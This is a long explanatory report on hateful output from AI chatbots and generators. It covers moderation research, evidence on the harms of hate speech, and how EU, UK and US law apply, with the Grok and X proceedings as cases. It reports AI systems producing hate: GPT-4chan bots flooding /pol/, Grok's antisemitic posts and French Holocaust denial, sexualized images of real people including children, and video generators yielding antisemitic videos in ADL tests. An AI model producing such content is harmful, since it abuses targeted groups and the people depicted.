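Hateful chatbot output could plausibly end up in the training data of later models, but this is largely undocumented. CyberWell argues that antisemitism on sites such as Reddit may enter models and spread again in their output. Its evidence is partly that AI systems often cite Reddit, but a chatbot can cite a page it found through a search without having trained on it. People also write most of the antisemitism on Reddit, so a model learning from it would not by itself show that machine-written hate returns to models. GPT-4chan is a clearer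 example of how that could happen, because anyone who later collected /pol/ posts from mid-2022 as training data would also have collected some of the bots' posts unless they removed them.

### How much can platforms stop afterward?

Once hateful output reaches a platform, stopping it depends mainly on the platform's moderation. The Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues is the best evidence on how well moderation can work, although its tweets predate ChatGPT, so people presumably wrote nearly all of them. The researchers sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted in one day, in eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Three people labeled each sampled tweet.

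Users posted an estimated 225,000 hateful tweets in these languages that day, including 11,000 violent ones. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets. Twitter was much stricter about scams and adult content. Compared with neutral tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone and adult content 17 points more likely, while hateful tweets were almost equally likely to be gone.

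The detectors made too many mistakes for automatic removal to solve the problem, particularly in languages from outside Europe. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and human moderators decide which to remove. Tweets ranked higher if they seemed more hateful and received more engagement in their first ten minutes. With the number of moderators the company had reported, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German users would have seen a real improvement, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated".

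More moderators could prevent much more exposure. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of it would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. The German part would cost about $21 million a year. These estimates depend on moderators acting soon after a tweet appears, and they use engagement as a stand-in for how many people saw it. They also cover only text, and reviewing a video takes longer than reading a tweet.

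### Does this support stopping hate at the generator?

The study only indirectly supports stopping hateful videos before anyone can post them. It shows that platforms left most hate online, which makes earlier prevention more attractive. But Tonneau and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of resources, not the limits of the technology, and recommend more human review on the platforms.

A generator's provider and a platform also have different information. The provider has the prompt, which may state the hateful purpose openly, and can act before anyone else sees the result, but it can't tell which outputs will spread. A platform can direct its moderators to the few posts that are attracting attention, while a provider would have to check everything, much of which never leaves the user's computer. The provider's detectors would also face the same problem of false alarms when hate is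 rare.

Detection within the chat is even more limited for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The user can leave out the filter, and no company can read the prompts or close an account. According to Fortune, people downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,000 times before the model-sharing site Hugging Face cut off access, which could not delete their copies. For images, the Indian report lists Stable Diffusion, which is also open, alongside the commercial services Midjourney and DALL·E. The platform where hateful output appears is the main remaining defense when the model runs on somebody's laptop.

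Filters in the generators can still stop a lot of hateful content, because most people use whatever tool is easiest. CyberWell and Media Matters mainly name commercial tools, such as Veo, Sora and the music generator Suno, and the companies behind them could refuse far more requests than they have. Ynet's *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows* reports that when the ADL tested four video generators with 50 prompts, the tools produced antisemitic or extremist videos at least 40% of the time.

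No one knows how many users would switch to an open model if commercial tools refused. OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora in March 2026, for business reasons, offers a rough test. A drop in hateful videos afterward would suggest that convenience matters, although users could also have moved to another commercial generator.

### What hate speech does to people

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of the harm. It combines 55 studies of hate speech in general, published up to 2021, so it includes nothing from current chatbots or video generators. The table gives some of its results as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

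| Outcome | Type of study | *d* | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 1.11 | 2 |
| Negative attitudes toward the group | Experiments | 0.41 | 8 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | −0.31 | 2 |
| Offline violent behavior | Correlational | 0.47 | 2 |
| Life satisfaction | Correlational | −0.19 | 3 |

**Psychological harm.** Exposure to hate has a very large effect on depressive symptoms. The average person exposed to it would have more symptoms than about 87% of those who were not. But the estimate comes from only two experiments, and the review found no general increase in negative emotions about the hateful content itself, so the true effect may well be smaller. The link with lower life satisfaction is weaker and could run in either direction, since unhappy people may spend more time where hate is common.

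Exposure to hate speech made people's attitudes toward the targeted group more negative, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a large one (0.005 to 0.824). It did not increase support for political violence. Attitudes may worsen because people get used to hate. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) argue that frequent exposure makes verbal abuse seem less serious and lowers people's opinion of its victims. They base this on two national surveys, with 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with only 76. If they are right, a stream of "funny" racist videos could do harm even if no single video persuades anyone.

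**Offline violence.** The correlation in the table can't show that hate speech causes violence, because violent people may seek out hate speech. Madriaza and colleagues also found no direct effect on hate crimes. The strongest evidence of a causal link comes from Germany, where Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more crimes against refugees in towns with heavier social media use than in otherwise similar towns. To test whether social media was part of the cause, they used Facebook and internet outages, which interrupt people's access for reasons unrelated to local tensions. They conclude that social media can help violence spread.

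A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), examined a German law that fined platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. It found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media, partly by making it harder for attackers to coordinate. Attitudes toward refugees did not change.

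This seems to conflict with the Twitter study, in which hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than those in languages without such a law. The two results are compatible if the law made people write less hateful posts in the first place, which Jiménez Durán and colleagues also observed. According to an article from Bocconi University, similar rules might not have the same effect elsewhere, and their long-term effect on self-censorship is unknown.

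A video can inspire people or let them meet in the comments, but a hateful reply in a private chat doesn't connect the user with anyone else. If coordination is the main link between online hate and violence, private replies should be less dangerous in this respect than public posts, though a chatbot could still help one person plan an attack.

Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, propose using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, which would preserve more of the discussion and make it less toxic. But a politer version of a hateful argument is still hateful, and detectors are much more likely to miss it.

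### Does AI add much to what people already write?

One argument that hateful chatbot output adds little harm is that hateful material is already plentiful. People posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in one day in 2022, without help from ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted such material already had more than they could read, and most other people weren't looking for it. The content is also familiar. Khan, who co-wrote the Indian report, said that AI is "not creating new hate but automating existing hate", according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Images Fuel Surge Of Anti-Muslim Hate In India, Finds Report*.

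There is some evidence that AI makes old hate more popular. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM examined one X account with more than 600,000 followers and found that the account's posts with AI-generated images got over three times as many views and comments as its regular posts. This is only one account, though, and it may have saved the images for its most provocative subjects. CyberWell reports that calls for violence or justifications of it were more than twice as common in its AI collection as in the antisemitic posts it collected from ordinary users. Much of that difference could come from "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", which makes up a significant share of the AI collection.

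The skeptics are probably right about plain text on a large platform. If all 15,000 of GPT-4chan's posts from that first day had been hateful and had gone to Twitter instead, they would have increased the daily number of hateful tweets by less than 7%. But they made up a tenth of all posts on /pol/, and could have made up most of the posts on a smaller forum. AI also makes a bigger difference to video than to text, because writing a slur never took any skill, while a convincing video of a fictional rabbi required actors, a camera and some money until recently.

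## What does the law require of chatbot providers?

European and British law regulate hateful chatbot output mainly when it is illegal and reaches people through a social network or search engine. American law requires almost nothing, because most hate speech is legal in the United States. All three systems leave hateful replies in private chats with standalone chatbots largely unregulated, although the British government plans to regulate the illegal ones.

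### Why chatbots fit poorly

Internet law has long held writers responsible for their text and given the companies that store or display it limited duties, such as removing an illegal post after somebody reports it. A chatbot's provider fits neither role well, because the user makes the request, the provider's model generates the words, and a hateful claim in the output may have come from other people's posts.

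Criminal laws on hate speech are also hard to apply to chatbots, because the offenses usually require an audience. European Union countries must outlaw *public* incitement to violence or hatred on grounds such as race and religion, but a chatbot's private reply has only one reader. The same paragraph can therefore be lawful in a chat and illegal once the user posts it publicly. Many offenses also depend on intent, which a court can look for only in a person.

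The table applies the law to three situations.

| Situation | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot replies privately | The AI Act applies, but has no specific rule on hate speech | The main duties apply only if the chatbot searched the web or users can share the reply | Nearly all hateful replies are lawful |
| A bot replies publicly on a large platform | The platform must assess and reduce the risk | The platform has duties if the reply is illegal | The reply is lawful unless it is, for example, a threat |
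| A user posts generated material | The same rules apply as to any other post | The same rules apply as to any other post | The user is responsible for anything illegal, and the platform is mostly immune |

### The European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online content, does not define hate speech. Under the DSA, illegal content is whatever EU or national law prohibits, so what counts as illegal varies between member states.

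The act's first set of duties concerns illegal content and applies to hosts of all sizes. A host must let people report such content, decide on the reports, and give reasons to users whose posts it removes. A host that knows a post is illegal and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. But governments may not require hosts to monitor everything that users post.

The second set, on systemic risks, applies only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Harm to fundamental rights can include discrimination, so these duties can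 extend to some lawful hate speech.

The systemic risk duties suit chatbots better because they cover the design of a service and its related systems, whoever wrote the text. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examines the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. Microsoft's Copilot is in a similar position as part of Bing, which Stanusch and colleagues cite as an example of a very large search engine with a built-in chatbot.

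A standalone chatbot is harder to classify. It might count as a search engine if it searches the web, or as a host if users can publish their conversations through it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish transparency reports under the DSA, so they accept that at least some of its duties apply to them. But a reply that the model writes from its training for one reader is not content that a user provided.

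The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, but it does little about hate speech. It requires providers to tell people they are talking to a machine and to mark generated material so software can recognize it. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The legal definition of these risks includes harm to fundamental rights, which could cover a model that produces hate on a large scale. But the EU's 2025 code of practice singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Stanusch and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the act does not address content moderation or freedom of expression.

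A provider could therefore comply with the marking rule even if its generator produced racist videos, as long as each was marked. The EU has been stricter about sexual images. Its ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs took effect in early December 2026, but the EU has no equivalent ban for hateful output.

### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to the communications regulator Ofcom (2026), a chatbot is exempt if it allows people to interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

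Even when a chatbot falls under the act, some of its replies do not. The duties on illegal content apply to material that users share or that people find through search results. If a user asks for news coverage of a new mosque and the chatbot searches the web, the act can apply to the answer. If a user asks for a racist joke and the model writes one without searching, the act generally does not apply to the joke unless users can share it on the service.

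The act covers much more chatbot output when users can share it. According to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the act covers services where users can share a chatbot's output with one another, including in group chats. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that if somebody posts a generated image on social media, the platform has to treat it like one made by a person.

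The act treats content that a user generates with an automated tool as the user's own, which fits a public reply that somebody requested from Grok. A post that Grok wrote without a request might be harder to classify, because a bot counts as a user in its own right only if the platform's provider does not control it, and X and xAI have the same owner.

Under the act, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove those quickly once they know about them. The priority offenses include stirring up racial hatred. Platforms do not have to remove lawful hate speech for adults, but they must protect children from some of it, including abuse based on race, religion or disability.

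The government now plans to close the gap for standalone chatbots. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers extend the illegal-content duties to any internet service that can generate AI content. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation that runs until January 26, 2027, and it intends to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. It is consulting on how to close the gap, not whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

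The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), emphasizes child sexual abuse material, intimate images and encouragement of suicide. Reuters also mentions fraud and terrorist content. Neither mentions hate speech, but the new power covers all illegal AI-generated content, so the regulations could include illegal hate speech unless ministers exclude it.

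They might still affect few private replies, since text that only one person reads is unlikely to stir up hatred. The second half of the power may matter more, because it also covers the *use* of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offenses. For example, a chatbot might draft a leaflet for someone who intends to use it to stir up racial hatred. The draft may not be illegal while it stays in the chat, but the chatbot has helped to prepare an offense.

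### The United States

The First Amendment protects most hate speech from government restriction. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court confirmed that speech does not lose protection merely because it demeans people for their race, religion or similar characteristics. The narrow exceptions include true threats and speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. Courts would therefore probably strike down a law that required chatbots to block all hate speech.

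Even reporting requirements may be unconstitutional. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, among other things. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment.

The First Amendment restricts governments, so companies can set stricter rules for their own chatbots. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. The same reasoning would make it hard for a government to forbid a chatbot provider from filtering hate speech.

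Courts have not decided whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. Even if a model has no right to speak, its users may have a right to receive its output, which would also limit the government's power to regulate that output.

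Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over information that somebody else provided. It does not protect a company that created the information "in whole or in part". Whether this immunity covers text that a model generates is unsettled.

Some argue that Section 230 does not protect chatbot providers because a chatbot composes new sentences. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text would fall outside the law, and its two main sponsors have taken the same view. Others argue that the law does protect providers, because a model responds to a user's request by rearranging what other people wrote, and courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages.

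Whether a chatbot created a hateful message may depend on the exchange. When Tay repeated a user's message word for word, the user had supplied all of the information. It looks much more like creation when a user asks for ten jokes about a minority and the model writes them from the topic alone. Most hateful chatbot output resembles this second case.

Providers often don't need Section 230 immunity for hate speech, because people usually can't sue over a lawful insult to an entire group. Whether that immunity applies becomes important when a reply defames or threatens a particular person, as some of Grok's posts about Will Stancil arguably did. Section 230 also protects providers that in good faith block material they consider objectionable, so a company that filters too much faces little legal risk.

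### Holocaust denial in France

France has gone further than most countries in acting against a chatbot over hateful output. Publicly denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. In November 2025, Grok wrote on X, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection. Paris prosecutors added the denial to their existing criminal investigation of X, and investigators searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026. By then the investigation also covered sexual deepfakes.

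Prosecutors could investigate without a special law on chatbots because the post was public and its content matched a specific offense. A conviction would be harder, since a court would have to decide which person or company was responsible for a sentence that nobody wrote or approved. The investigation does not establish that X or xAI broke the law.

### Proceedings against X and xAI

Most of the large cases involving X and Grok are about other matters. The table covers the proceedings in the EU and the UK.

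| Proceeding | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU inquiries about Grok's July 2025 posts | Antisemitic chatbot output | The Commission questioned X in September 2025 |
| UK commitments by X | Illegal hate and terrorist posts | X is reporting to Ofcom every quarter |
| EU investigation of Grok's introduction on X | Mainly sexualized images | Open in early December 2026 |
| UK investigation of X | Sexualized images made with Grok | Open, and narrowed in October 2026 |
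| EU fine of €120 million | Blue checkmarks, advertising and data access | X is challenging it in court |

**Hate speech.** After Grok's antisemitic posts, Poland asked the Commission to investigate under the DSA (Stieffatre, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*). The Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting on July 15, 2025 (Swindle, 2025, *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*). On September 19, it sent X a request for information that included questions about the posts (IT-Online). These were inquiries, and the fine that followed in December concerned different conduct.

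X's hate speech commitments in Britain concern what users post on X, not what Grok writes. X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Ofcom accepted the commitments on May 15 (Ofcom, 2026) and confirmed that they were separate from its Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026).

X met the targets in its first quarterly report, but in October Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively it removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is possible because the targets measure how quickly X reviews reports, not whether its decisions are right. A platform could meet them by rejecting every report within an hour. The 24-hour average also allows long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports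 in 10 hours, the rest could take more than four days each and X would still meet the target.

**Sexualized images.** In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to make sexualized images. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026, but a gap in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could access some pornography on X, and X changed its system in response. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, without making a finding on its duties to protect children, and promised another update before the end of the year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

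The European Commission opened the EU's case on January 26 with *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Images prompted the case, but a decision that X should have assessed Grok would also require it to examine the risk of hate speech. Vergnolle considers the case a test of the whole system. If the Commission can't enforce the law against child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, she sees little hope of it doing so for more disputed content.

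If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It first publishes preliminary findings and lets the company reply, which is one reason cases take years. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to correct the earlier violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is still asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

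### Should the law require filters?

The British government's main argument for regulating standalone chatbots is that chatbots posing the same risk should face the same rules. The law now covers a chatbot that searches the web but not an equally risky one that doesn't. The government also argues that harm in private chats is hard for parents and regulators to notice, so relying on complaints, as platform law largely does, would miss much of it.

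Supporters of a legal duty can also argue that voluntary filters depend on each company's priorities. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. She argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A legal minimum would keep companies with safeguards from losing customers to companies without them.

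The free-speech objection to a filtering duty is that it would make companies block too much. UK fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, while a company that wrongly blocks a history lesson seldom pays anything. When hate speech is rare, most of the messages a filter flags can already be false alarms, and a company afraid of fines would probably lower its threshold for flagging, which would add more.

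Limiting the duty to illegal speech would reduce the problem, but illegality is even harder for software to judge than hate, because it depends on the country, the audience and the speaker's intent. A better rule would require companies to measure how often their filters wrongly block speech and how often they miss hate speech, publish the results and let users appeal. Regulators could then penalize companies for too many errors of either kind.

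Governments can also use a filtering duty against their critics. One article of China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibits both content that promotes ethnic hatred and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In a democracy, independent courts and a narrow definition of hate speech could prevent such abuse, but a global company may build one filter and use it in countries where those protections are weak.

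The main privacy risk of a legal duty, as with voluntary scanning, comes from keeping and sharing chats, though critics also object that companies would have to inspect every private conversation. A duty to store flagged chats or report them to the police would be far more intrusive than an automatic check that keeps no record. The new British power lets ministers extend reporting duties for child sexual abuse material to AI services, but it doesn't cover hate speech. Lawmakers could protect privacy further by explicitly ruling out a duty to keep or report private chats flagged only for hate.

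Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argues that the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive and that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate it further. The new power lets ministers write different rules for different services and exempt some entirely, which could produce the complexity Fava describes. Vergnolle questions whether the EU should keep adding rules before it has enforced the ones it has.

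These objections have the least force against bots that post publicly. Hate speech laws can apply directly to those bots' replies because the replies have an audience, and checking them doesn't expose anyone's private conversation. The case for requiring providers to filter private chats is much weaker, because fewer of the replies are illegal and mistakes are harder for outsiders to see.
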